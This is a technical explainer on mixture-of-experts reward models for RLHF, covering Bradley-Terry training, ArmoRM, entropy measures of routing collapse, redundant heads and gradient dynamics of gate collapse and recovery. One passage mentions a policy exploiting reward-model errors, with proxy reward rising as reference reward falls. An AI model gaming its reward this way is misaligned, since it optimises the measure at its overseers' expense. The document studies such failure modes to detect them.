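# Routing collapse and degenerate weighting in mixture-of-experts reward models

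## How a reward model combines several scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its answers instead of on examples of correct ones. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy at this stage, until its responses score higher.

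Most reward models produce a single score. Some produce several, such as one each for helpfulness, safety and honesty, and use a small learned network to set how much each counts for a given prompt. The parts that produce the separate scores are called heads, or reward experts, and the network that weights them is called the gate, or router. This design comes from mixture-of-experts networks and shares some of their faults. The gate can put all its weight on one head, or weight all heads equally whatever the prompt. The weights can also vary as they should but make little difference because the heads have become near copies of one another.

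### From comparisons to a training signal

The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, give the standard form. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then the probability that an annotator prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

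The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(margin), over the annotated pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. Since the loss depends only on the difference, adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change it, so a reward model's scores have no meaningful zero.

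The reinforcement-learning stage then looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The coefficient η sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model's scores are trustworthy only for responses somewhat like those in its training data. The policy that exactly maximizes the objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / η). With η at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000, so a small error in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. For much the same reason, Nadaf (2026) calls the reward model the most safety-critical part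 of the pipeline in *reward-lens*, which describes a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models.

The score the policy trains on is a proxy reward because it only approximates what people want. Researchers often check it against a reference reward, the score that a more trusted model gives to the same responses. *UMM-RM* (2025) treats a proxy reward that keeps rising while the reference reward falls as the sign that the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors.

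### Heads and a gate

A reward model with K heads and a gate computes

R(x, y) = g_1(x) · r_1(x, y) + … + g_K(x) · r_K(x, y).

Here r_k is the score from head k and g_k is its gate weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The gate produces one raw number per head, the logit z_k(x), and a softmax function turns the logits into weights: g_k = exp(z_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all heads. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the differences between logits. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax can make the weights sharper or flatter.

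In most text reward models of this kind, the gate's only input is the prompt, so both responses in a comparison get the same weights. The total margin is then m = g_1 D_1 + … + g_K D_K, where D_k is the margin on head k and g_k is that head's weight. The policy also cannot change the weights by writing differently. This protection is lost when the gate's input includes the behaviour being evaluated. *PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model for agents that act in sequences of steps, computes its weights from the recorded segment of behaviour, so two segments in one comparison can receive different weights.

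The two common ways to train such a model on preferences differ in where the averaging happens. The pooled-score loss applies the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(m), to the total margin m. The mixture loss first turns each head's margin D_k into a probability and then averages the probabilities, giving −log( g_1 σ(D_1) + … + g_K σ(D_K) ). *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the mixture loss. It treats each comparison as coming from one of K hidden groups of annotators, and the gate estimates from the prompt how likely each group is. Its heads need no labels such as "helpfulness" or "safety".

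Pooling the margins and using the mixture loss can give very different probabilities. If two heads have equal weight and margins of +10 and −1, the pooled margin is 4.5, which gives the preferred response a probability of 0.99 because the first head's margin far outweighs the second's. Under the mixture loss the probability is 0.63, because no head can contribute more than its own weight, however large its score.

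### Not the experts inside a language model

Much of what researchers know about gates comes from language models, where "mixture of experts" means something different. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to a 1991 design by Jacobs and colleagues, in which several small networks ran on every input and a gate blended their outputs. This is dense, or soft, routing, in which every expert gets some weight. Large language models instead use sparse routing. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the router picks the k experts with the highest logits, gives the rest a weight of zero and skips their computation.

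Routing in a language model is meant to skip most experts, so that each token uses only part of the model's stored capacity. Kimi K2, one of Li's examples, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion of them on any one token, choosing 8 of 384 experts. Each expert produces an intermediate vector, which later layers can rework or compensate for.

Sparse routing saves almost no compute in a gated reward model. A head is typically one linear function on top of a network with billions of parameters, so running all the heads adds very little computation, and routing is usually dense. The weighted sum is the model's final output, so the weights determine what the policy will be optimised for. If the safety head gets a weight of 0.01 on a dangerous request, no later layer can correct the error.

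This affects how far findings about language models apply to reward models. In a language model, uneven use of experts is itself a problem, because overloaded experts slow down the hardware and neglected ones receive little training. Li notes that even use improves throughput but doesn't show that the experts have specialised usefully. In a reward model, uneven use may be correct, for instance if most prompts are about code. A softmax gate works the same way mathematically in both settings, but a bad gate has different consequences in each, so applying a result about expert layers to reward heads requires an argument. A reward model can also contain expert layers like those in language models, as *UMM-RM* does. The routing weights in these layers mix internal features rather than objectives, so they are grouped with language models here.

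### ArmoRM

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known gated reward model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model). Its aim was to make reward models interpretable. If the total score splits into named parts, a developer can see when a response scored well for its length and not for its content, and can reduce the weight on length.

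Wang and colleagues built the model in two stages on a Llama-3 8B network, which they took from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and kept frozen. For the first stage, they gathered absolute ratings (such as 4 out of 5 for honesty, rather than "A is better than B") from eight datasets covering 19 objectives. Five objectives are human ratings from HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five are GPT-4 ratings from UltraFeedback, and five concern code. The other four are a yes-or-no safety label and three overall quality scores. The researchers rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1 and fitted one linear function per objective by least squares, skipping any objective for which an example had no rating. Because the network was frozen, this was ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a CPU.

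The second stage adds the gate, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its input is the backbone's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Because the backbone processes text from left to right, that state contains nothing about the response, and it comes free with the pass that scores the response. The gate has roughly six million parameters, less than a thousandth of the backbone's count. It trains alone, with the heads frozen too, for 10,000 steps on comparisons from ten preference datasets. The loss is the pooled-score loss with one addition, a learned scale β that multiplies the total margin and starts at 100. (Before the weighting, a separate correction reduces the heads' shared liking for long answers.)

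A starting value of 100 makes sense because heads that predict ratings between 0 and 1 produce tiny margins. Nadaf compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, an ordinary single-score model of similar size, on about 695 preference pairs, using the plain average of ArmoRM's heads as a stand-in for its gated total. The typical margin was between 0.02 and 0.10 for ArmoRM and between 4.5 and 9.4 for Skywork-Reward. Without a scale, a margin of 0.05 gives a predicted probability of 0.51, and the loss is nearly the same for a good gate as for a bad one. Multiplied by 100, the same margin gives 0.99. The scale never changes which response scores higher, but it does change how strongly the training data affect the gate.

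On RewardBench, the standard test at the time, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in 2024, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons, which rose from 65.1 to 76.8, and reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 97.3. Ordinary chat fell slightly, from 99.4 to 96.9. It is unclear how much of this is due to the gate, because the two models differ in their heads and the heads' training data as well as in the weighting, and Wang and colleagues give no score for the same 19 heads under fixed or equal weights. They also publish no figures on how the weights vary from prompt to prompt.

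Other reward models now score well above ArmoRM. The best score in *Skill-RM* (2026) on the harder RewardBench 2 is 85.0, while Malik and colleagues measured 66.5 for ArmoRM. The best score in *Skill-RM* on another test, RM-Bench, is 92.8. ArmoRM's lead over plain Bradley-Terry models has also become less consistent. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues averaged six scores from five newer benchmarks and got 62.3 for ArmoRM and 64.3 for FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry model on Llama-3. ArmoRM is still ahead of FsfairX on RewardBench 2, by 66.5 to 62.9. It remains the natural running example because its parts are public and simple enough to reason about.

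Each of ArmoRM's 19 heads is a linear function of the same backbone features, so each corresponds to a direction in feature space, and the gated total corresponds to a weighted average of those directions. The gate's purpose is to make this average depend on the prompt. As Nadaf points out, ArmoRM therefore has no single reward direction, whereas an ordinary reward model has a fixed one. In this report, a gate has failed when the average no longer changes in any way that affects the reward, which makes the model equivalent to an ordinary single-score model even though it still has 19 labeled heads.

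### Telling the failures apart with two entropies

Two of the ways to fail are visible in the gate weights alone. Single-expert collapse means that one head gets nearly all the weight on every prompt. Uniform collapse means that all heads get nearly equal weight on every prompt. To separate them from each other and from a working gate takes two numbers, both built on entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread:

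H(g) = −( g_1 log g_1 + … + g_K log g_K ) / log K.

Dividing the entropy by log K makes H range from 0, when one head has all the weight, to 1, when all heads have equal weight. Per-prompt entropy is the average of H over many prompts, and it measures how evenly the gate spreads weight on individual prompts. Batch entropy is H computed once, after averaging the weights over the prompts, and it measures how evenly the gate uses the heads overall.

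The table gives invented weights for three heads (helpfulness, safety and honesty, in that order) on three prompts.

| Pattern | Coding task | Dangerous request | Question about a disputed fact | Per-prompt entropy | Batch entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy routing | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Single-expert collapse | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
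| Uniform collapse | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither number is enough by itself. Batch entropy is 1.00 for both the healthy gate and the uniform one, so a developer who monitors only overall use of the heads would miss a gate whose weights barely respond to the prompt. Per-prompt entropy is low for both the healthy gate and the gate stuck on one head, so it can't distinguish them.

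Batch entropy is never lower than the average per-prompt entropy, because averaging distributions evens them out. The gap between them measures how much the prompt determines the weights (it equals the mutual information between prompt and head, divided by log K). A gap near zero means the gate is constant in practice, though its weights need not be extreme. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every prompt give a moderate value of 0.82 for both entropies, but three fixed numbers could replace the gate.

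Other fields use the same pair of measures. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, trained small mixtures on image classification and tabular prediction and reported "local" (per-sample) and "global" (dataset-wide) usage, both computed from normalised entropy. In one variant on the tabular tasks, local usage fell to about 1%, close to one expert per sample, while global usage stayed broad. This matches the healthy row of the table, though the system was not a reward model. *Modality-Guided Mixture of Structured Experts with Entropy-Triggered Routing for Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) uses the distinction to train a recommender system. Training first spreads weight over the experts and then, once coverage is wide enough, sharpens the choice for each instance.

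Batch entropy depends on the prompts in the batch, so even a good gate may favour one head throughout a thousand coding prompts. Dividing entropy by log K also hides the number of heads involved. A scaled entropy of 0.5 corresponds to about 1.7 equally weighted heads out of 3, but to about 4.4 out of ArmoRM's 19. A prompt that raises two concerns at once ought to get mixed weights, so the lowest possible per-prompt entropy is not a goal.

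Equal weights can be a reasonable choice, but a gate that collapses to them is a problem when the developer believes it is adapting. The reward model in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has five heads (accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity) and deliberately averages their scores. The 8B version scores 69.5 on RewardBench 2, a little above ArmoRM, but the two also differ in backbone and training data. Veselý and Jitaru found fixed equal weights worse than a learned router on all four of their tasks, though in small networks that were not reward models. Whether a plain average is good enough depends on the heads. ProbeRM's five heads bear on nearly every prompt. Only one of ArmoRM's 19 heads is explicitly about safety, and a uniform gate would give it a weight of about 5% even on a request for help with a weapon.

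### Redundant heads

The third failure does not show in either entropy because it is in the heads, which agree so closely that the weights hardly matter. Suppose the three heads in the table give margins of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 on a pair of responses. The healthy gate's three sets of weights give total margins of 1.00, 1.09 and 0.92, and equal weights give 1.00. If the heads' margins are instead 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, the same three sets of weights give 1.78, −0.78 and 0.50, so the preferred response changes with the prompt. The entropies are 0.36 and 1.00 in both cases, although the gate affects which response is preferred only in the second.

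Moving a share s of the weight from some heads to others changes the total margin by at most s times the spread between the largest and smallest head margins. If the heads' margins are nearly equal on every pair, the spread is small and the gate has little effect on the total margin. Heads are redundant when their margins are so correlated that changing the gate weights hardly changes the reward. They are partly redundant if one head's margins are always, say, three times another's, because shifting weight between those two changes the size of the reward but never the winner. Redundancy shows up in the correlation between margins rather than raw scores, because two heads can tend to give high scores to the same prompts but rank the responses to them differently.

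The heads of a reward model are probably somewhat redundant, because they usually share a backbone and better responses tend to be better in several respects at once. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) treats a positive correlation between the combined attribute scores and overall preference as a natural assumption. Some of ArmoRM's objectives overlap. Helpfulness appears twice, once from HelpSteer and once from UltraFeedback, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues noticed these overlaps but kept the objectives separate because different judges had rated them under different rubrics, with about 200 human annotators for HelpSteer and GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. This is reasonable, since the two helpfulness heads may disagree in informative ways. But keeping both also means that a gate can shift weight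 from one to the other, and look responsive, with little effect on the total score.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a training framework for medical language models, corrects directly for redundancy among reward signals. It multiplies each signal's weight by 1 / (1 + the sum of its absolute correlations with the other signals). Two identical signals that are uncorrelated with the others each get a factor of one half, so together they count as one.

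The clearest warning against relying on entropy comes from outside reward modelling. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) trained a classifier with seven experts to recognise emotions from speech, text and motion data. Its router had collapsed, with a per-sample entropy of 0.24 and an effective number of experts of 1.88. When they shared information among the three kinds of input before routing, entropy rose to 0.54, the effective number of experts rose to 3.25, and different emotions began to go to different experts. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 67.8%, well within the variation between runs. They think the router had learned to tell inputs apart but the experts had not learned to produce different outputs. However, they did not directly measure how similar the outputs were, and six runs per condition may have been too few to detect a real gain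 of a few points. Still, they examined the routing in three runs of the original design, and the most collapsed of these was also the most accurate in that condition, at 71.6%.

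## Why a gate concentrates on one expert

Single-expert collapse can be the right response to the training data. If one head ranks responses best on every prompt, a gate trained to predict preferences should give that head nearly all the weight. But collapse can also start by chance. A head that happens to start slightly ahead gains weight, which strengthens its training signal and puts it further ahead. The gradients of the two losses show how strong this feedback loop is and when it is absent.

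### The gradient of the pooled-score loss

Let b be the scale on the total margin m (ArmoRM's β). The loss on one comparison is then L = −log σ(b·m). It responds to the total margin at the rate

∂L/∂m = −b · σ(−b·m).

The factor σ(−b·m) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, so a comparison the model already ranks correctly and confidently has almost no effect.

Raising the logit z_k takes weight from the other heads, because the weights sum to 1. Head k's own weight rises at the rate g_k(1 − g_k), and every other head j loses weight at the rate g_j g_k. Multiplying each change by the margin of the head concerned, and adding up, gives ∂m/∂z_k = g_k(D_k − m). The gradient on the logit is therefore

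∂L/∂z_k = −b · σ(−b·m) · g_k · (D_k − m).

Gradient descent raises a head's logit if its margin is above the weighted average m and lowers it if its margin is below m. The factor g_k makes this change proportional to the head's current weight.

The same factor appears in the head's own learning signal:

∂L/∂D_k = −b · σ(−b·m) · g_k.

A head with a weight of 0.9 gets nine times the signal of a head with a weight of 0.1. The error term also depends on the total margin rather than the head's own, so once a leading head has made the total large, a neglected head learns almost nothing, even from comparisons it would get wrong on its own. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor for experts inside text classifiers, so it is not specific to reward models.

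### Three updates by hand

Suppose two heads, A and B, have margins of 1.2 and 0.4 on one comparison, with equal weights, b = 1 and a step size of 2. The total margin is 0.80 and σ(−0.80) is 0.31. A's logit rises by 2 × 0.31 × 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.124 and B's falls by the same amount, so A's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The table shows repeated updates on the same comparison, both for frozen heads and for heads whose margins also train at the same step size.

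| Updates | Frozen heads: weight of A | Frozen heads: total margin | Trained heads: weight of A | Trained heads: margins of A and B | Trained heads: total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.20, 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1.51, 0.71 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.78, 0.92 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 2.01, 1.07 | 1.68 |

In the third update the trained head A improves by 0.23 and B by only 0.15, because A now has most of the weight. The gap between their margins has grown from 0.80 to 0.94. This wider gap moves more weight toward A, but training the heads also raises the total margin, which reduces the error that moves the gate. As a result, A's weight is slightly lower than with frozen heads. Repeating a single comparison exaggerates this reduction in error, since a real dataset keeps supplying comparisons that the model still gets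 wrong.

The gap in weight between a head and an exact copy of it can even grow. Suppose two identical heads have weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and a third, worse head has the remaining 0.3. Both copies have margins above the average, so both logits rise, but the logit of the copy with more weight rises a third faster. *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling* (2025) reports results consistent with this for a gate that combines the predictions of three models of airflow around vehicles. Without an added entropy term, the gate gave nearly all the weight to the strongest model across almost the whole vehicle. When the researchers supplied that model's predictions twice, the gate gave the two identical inputs very different weights.

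### Frozen heads and trained heads

ArmoRM has only half of the loop. Wang and colleagues froze the heads before training the gate, so gaining weight doesn't improve a head. If the gate could set the weights freely for each prompt, the pooled-score loss would be convex in those weights and so have no bad local minima. The gate might be slow to move away from the wrong head, but it wouldn't get stuck there. ArmoRM's gate is actually a neural network that shares its parameters across all prompts, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

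The large scale in ArmoRM (b = 100) also determines which comparisons move the gate. A total margin of +0.05 gives an error of 0.007, and a margin of −0.05 gives 0.993. A comparison that the model gets wrong by 0.05 therefore moves the gate about 150 times as much as one it gets right by 0.05. The gate shifts weight towards the heads that correct its current mistakes. If one head corrects most of them, the gate will concentrate on that head, which may improve accuracy on the training data.

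Shared gate parameters can turn concentration on individual prompts into single-expert collapse, where the gate favors the same expert on nearly every prompt. If the helpfulness expert has the largest margin on 90% of the training comparisons, those comparisons raise its logit partly through parameters that affect all prompts, including dangerous requests where the safety expert should get the most weight. The gate can correct this only if its input distinguishes dangerous requests from the rest.

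Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, found a severe case in time-series forecasting. They attached five experts and a gate to a pretrained network that starts by removing each input's mean and variance. When training also updated layers of that network, the gate's entropy fell to 0.000 in 7 of 12 configurations. In one run this took about 40 steps, while the gate on a network without that normalisation stayed near its maximum entropy for 400 steps. They attribute the collapse to the missing information in the gate's input, not the optimiser. Repeated runs also settled on different experts, which is hard to explain if the gate was finding the best one.

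### The gradient of the mixture loss

The mixture loss is L = −log P, where P = g_1 p_1 + … + g_K p_K and p_k = σ(D_k) is head k's own probability for the annotator's choice. The same softmax rule gives ∂P/∂z_k = g_k(p_k − P). Dividing by P and changing the sign gives

∂L/∂z_k = g_k − h_k, where h_k = g_k p_k / P.

The h_k sum to 1 and divide the credit for the prediction among the heads. Statisticians call h_k a posterior responsibility, which is the probability that the comparison came from hidden group k, given the annotator's choice. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) builds its gate's objective from these responsibilities. Gradient ascent on that objective would move the logits the same way, but the framework updates its gate with a regression-based approximation. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) uses the same mixture of Bradley-Terry models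 to train several policies instead of several reward heads.

For heads A and B at the start of the table, p is 0.769 and 0.599, P is 0.684, and A's credit is 0.562. The gradient for A's logit is 0.500 − 0.562 = −0.062, the same as under the pooled-score loss to three decimal places, and the second update again takes A's weight to 0.62. The gradients agree because with b = 1 and small margins both reduce to −g_k(D_k − m)/2. The mixture loss therefore does not protect against an early lead.

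The two losses train the heads differently when the heads disagree strongly. Suppose two heads have equal weights and margins of +2 and −3. Under the pooled-score loss, the total margin is −0.5, and both heads get the same learning signal, 0.31, towards the annotator's choice. Under the mixture loss, head k's signal is h_k · σ(−D_k), which gives 0.11 for the head that agrees with the annotator and 0.05 for the other. The mixture loss changes the dissenting head only slightly, so that head can keep representing people who would have chosen differently. *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021) derives the gradients of a pooled classifier and notes that the 1991 mixture-of-experts paper recommended a mixture likelihood to make experts specialise faster.

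Specialisation doesn't guarantee that every head keeps its weight. Since h_k contains g_k, a head with no weight gets no credit. A head with little weight regains it only if p_k/P averages more than 1 over the comparisons, that is, if it predicts the annotators' choices better than the mixture does. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on a comparison and the dominant head already predicts 0.7 for the majority choice. Any other head's ratio then averages 1. For example, a head that always predicts 0.5 averages 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5/0.3 = 1. Because the dominant head has learned the average opinion, this comparison doesn't raise the weight of a head that might have represented the minority. Shen and colleagues, who train the heads and gate together on this loss, add a penalty to stop one head from dominating.

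### Early reports and Kiselev's model

Researchers noticed this loop long before gated reward models existed. Eigen and colleagues described it in 2014 in a small stacked mixture and limited how much each expert could be used early in training. Shazeer and colleagues found it again in 2017 in much larger sparse language models, and explained that favoured experts train faster, so the gate sends them even more inputs. *RouterInterp* (2026) credits them with observing that, without intervention, these models tend to use only a few experts and leave the others undertrained.

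Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the loop to one equation. Two experts each have a score, and a softmax with temperature T turns the scores into selection probabilities. Selection adds to an expert's score in proportion to a reinforcement strength a, while both scores decay towards zero at a rate γ. If y is the difference between the scores, then on average

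dy/dt = a · tanh(y / 2T) − γ·y + δ.

The tanh term is the difference between the two selection probabilities, and δ is any outside bias towards one expert. With no bias, the balanced state, y = 0, is always an equilibrium. Near it, the reinforcement term is roughly (a/2T)·y, so a small lead grows if a/2T exceeds γ and decays otherwise. The balanced state is therefore unstable when a > 2γT.

Above that point there are two stable states, one favouring each expert, and chance or a small bias decides between them. With γ = T = 1 and a = 3, the favoured expert gets 93% of the selections. In the model, collapse also persists because a lead is harder to reverse than to establish. At a = 4, the formula implies that an outside bias against the leader must exceed 1.07 to reverse the lead, though a far smaller bias would have decided which expert led at the outset. For N experts the threshold becomes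 a = NγT, so for a given value of a, more experts make the balanced state harder to upset. Kiselev derives this threshold by analysing only small disturbances, and doesn't work out what happens with many experts once the balanced state is upset.

Simulations of the rule approximately reproduced the threshold. Kiselev also trained two small experts to recognise handwritten digits, sending each image to only one expert and deliberately biasing the choice towards one of them. As the bias grew, use became more uneven and accuracy fell. The experts had to be small for accuracy to fall, because one wide expert could solve the task alone, and collapse then hardly mattered. The heads of a reward model sit on a very capable backbone, so they may be closer to the wide-expert case. If so, good benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that the gate has not collapsed.

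The model assumes that selection itself earns reinforcement, whatever the quality of the expert. Reward heads behave differently, since two heads with equal margins exert no pull on the gate. But the gradients above give a similar threshold. Start from two heads with nearly equal weights and margins. Let y be A's lead in logits, Δ its lead in margin, u = b·σ(−b·m) the current error signal, and c the heads' learning rate divided by the gate's. Then, for small leads,

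dy/dt = (u/2)·Δ and dΔ/dt = c·(u/2)·y.

Each lead increases the other, so both grow exponentially at the rate (u/2)·√c. If the logit lead decays at a rate γ_z and the margin lead at γ_D, balance is unstable while c·u²/4 is greater than γ_z·γ_D. At the start of training, with b = 1, c = 1 and a total margin near zero, u is 0.5 and the left side is 0.0625. With both decay rates at 0.01, the right side is only 0.0001, so balance is unstable. These rates restore stability only once u falls below 0.02, at a total margin of about 3.9. The instability is therefore greatest early in training, before the model has learned to rank most comparisons. With frozen heads, c is 0 and this instability disappears, leaving only the pull from any lead the heads started with.

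### How weight collapses and recovers

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, give the most complete account of what happens to an expert after it has lost its weight. They study a softmax gate whose weighted output should match a fixed target y, with the squared distance as the loss. Write p for the vector of gate weights and G for the vector of loss gradients with respect to those weights. Continuous gradient descent on the logits then changes the weights at the rate

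dp/dt = −J(p)² G, where J(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ.

J is the Jacobian of the softmax, the matrix of derivatives of each weight with respect to each logit. It appears twice, first to convert the gradient on the weights into a gradient on the logits, and then to convert the change in the logits into a change in the weights. When a weight is small, each use of J multiplies by a factor close to that weight.

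For two experts the equation becomes dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² · A, where p is the weight of the better expert and A is its advantage, meaning how much faster the loss falls when weight goes to it instead of to the other. With A fixed, the better expert gains weight about 640 times more slowly at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. An expert with a very small weight can therefore recover very slowly even when its advantage is clear and constant.

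With fixed experts, concentration is often the best solution. The gate can produce only weighted averages of the experts' outputs, so it approaches the average closest to the target and drops the experts that don't contribute to it. In one example, three experts output the corners of a triangle and the target lies just outside one edge. The weight of the expert at the opposite corner fell below 0.2%. The theorem applies only once the loss is below that of every worse resting point, which can take a long time. Of 600 random starts in the triangle, 22 had not settled on the edge nearest the target when the simulation ended.

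If the experts also learn, at any positive learning rate, Xu and colleagues prove that the weights instead end at an interior point, where every expert keeps some share. The active experts learn to match the target and the remaining error shrinks exponentially, so the gate stops moving before any weight reaches zero. This argument gives no mechanism by which a neglected expert would regain weight. If the experts learn slowly, the gate also stays close to the path it would take with fixed experts over any finite period, so it can spend a long time near collapse before it stops.

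The guaranteed minimum share can be tiny. For two experts with equal starting weights, an initial error of 1 and initial outputs of about that size, the lower bound on each expert's share is only about 0.000006 if the experts and gate learn at the same rate. Real shares may be much larger than this worst-case bound, but shares can be "interior" without being balanced.

The time to recover depends on the other experts too. If x is the suppressed expert's weight, then

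dx/dt = x(1 − x)² · Γ, where Γ = Λ + x(1 + S)·A.

A is now the expert's advantage over the weighted average of its rivals. S is the sum of the squares of the rivals' shares of the remaining weight. Λ is the covariance between those shares and the rivals' loss gradients. It is positive when the rivals with the most weight are also doing worst. Their logits then fall quickly, which releases weight to the other experts, including the suppressed one. If Λ stays near a positive constant, recovery from a starting weight ε takes time proportional to log(1/ε). If Λ is zero and A is constant, it takes time proportional to 1/ε. More generally, if Γ is proportional to x^α for small x, with α > 0, the time grows as ε^(−α).

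With only two experts, Λ is always zero, so the slow case applies. The table shows the time to reach a weight of 0.5, calculated from the paper's two-expert formulas with A fixed at 1. The last column is for multiplicative updates, which change a weight in proportion to its current size and so involve J only once. The classical method of fitting a mixture works this way when it can set the weights directly. Each round replaces g_k with the average of h_k, so if a head predicts choices 10% better than the mixture, its weight grows by 10%, however small it is.

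| Starting weight | Gradient descent on logits | Multiplicative updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 |

Xu and colleagues checked the recovery laws in simulations built to satisfy the laws' assumptions, and the recovery times matched the predictions to within a few parts in ten million. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real networks behave this way.

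Their evidence from real networks comes from paired training runs of a six-layer Transformer with eight experts per layer, two of them active on each token. They trained it to predict the next token in news articles, without a balancing loss. In each of the four middle layers, they suppressed one expert for 1,024 steps, then set its average routing probability to 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4%. From each starting point, they trained two copies on identical batches. They trained one copy normally. In the other, for one class of article, they replaced the gate gradients for the suppressed expert and its strongest rival with the average of the two, so that this class no longer favoured either expert. They counted an expert as recovered once its average routing probability was at least 5% at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart.

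Removing the contrast delayed recovery. With no limit on how many tokens an expert could accept, the mean recovery time over the 1,024-step window rose by 44 steps (95% interval 31 to 58), from 796 to 840, over 16 random seeds. The share of experts that recovered fell from 44.5% to 35.9%. With a capacity limit and eight seeds, the delay was 59 steps (40 to 81) and the share fell from 40.6% to 32.0%. The starting probability mattered much more than the intervention. In normal training without a capacity limit, 86% of experts that started at a probability of 4% recovered within the window, compared with 11% of those that started at 0.5%.

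The experiment supports the claim that differences in gate gradients drive recovery, though the effect is modest. Xu and colleagues chose the mean-time measure after seeing the recovery curves and used the same 512 text sequences to select the experts and to measure their recovery. They suggest a control with matched gradient sizes to test whether the direction of the removed contrast mattered or only its size. The runs don't show whether recovery in a Transformer follows the logarithmic law or a power law.

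### What carries over to preference losses

The squared Jacobian appears unchanged in reward models because it comes from the softmax and from gradient descent on logits, and does not depend on the square loss. For two reward heads under the pooled-score loss, A's weight g_A changes at the rate 2u·g_A²·g_B²·Δ, where u is the error signal and Δ is the difference in margins. The product uΔ replaces the advantage. A head that has lost nearly all its weight therefore responds as slowly in a reward model as it does under the square loss.

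The interior endpoint isn't guaranteed for every loss, because the proof requires an error that can shrink to zero. The square loss has a target that the experts can reach, but the Bradley-Terry loss on a comparison with unanimous labels has no such target, since a larger margin always lowers it. Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to losses whose squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss fails this condition at large margins, where its squared gradient shrinks much faster than the loss.

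Solving the two-head equations for one unanimous comparison gives the opposite result. The leading head's advantage in margin keeps growing, and the trailing head's weight tends to zero in proportion to 1/(log t)², where t is training time. At that rate, going from 10,000 to 100,000 steps would cut the weight by only about a third. With frozen heads, the weight falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t. If annotators disagree, the target is finite again. With 80% agreement, the best value of b·m is log 4, or about 1.39, the loss near it behaves like a square loss, and the interior result holds for that comparison.

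The assumption of a common target is less realistic, because a reward model's gate must handle many prompts with shared parameters. Xu and colleagues show that, under the square loss, a simple linear gate that starts with the same weights on every prompt will begin to treat groups of prompts differently only if the differences between the groups' features line up with the errors. They don't extend the interior result to this case. The recovery times also assume an advantage that doesn't fade. Under the Bradley-Terry loss with b = 1, the error signal falls from 0.5 at a total margin of 0 to 0.018 at a total margin of 4, so a neglected head loses most of its chance to recover once the leader ranks the comparisons well.

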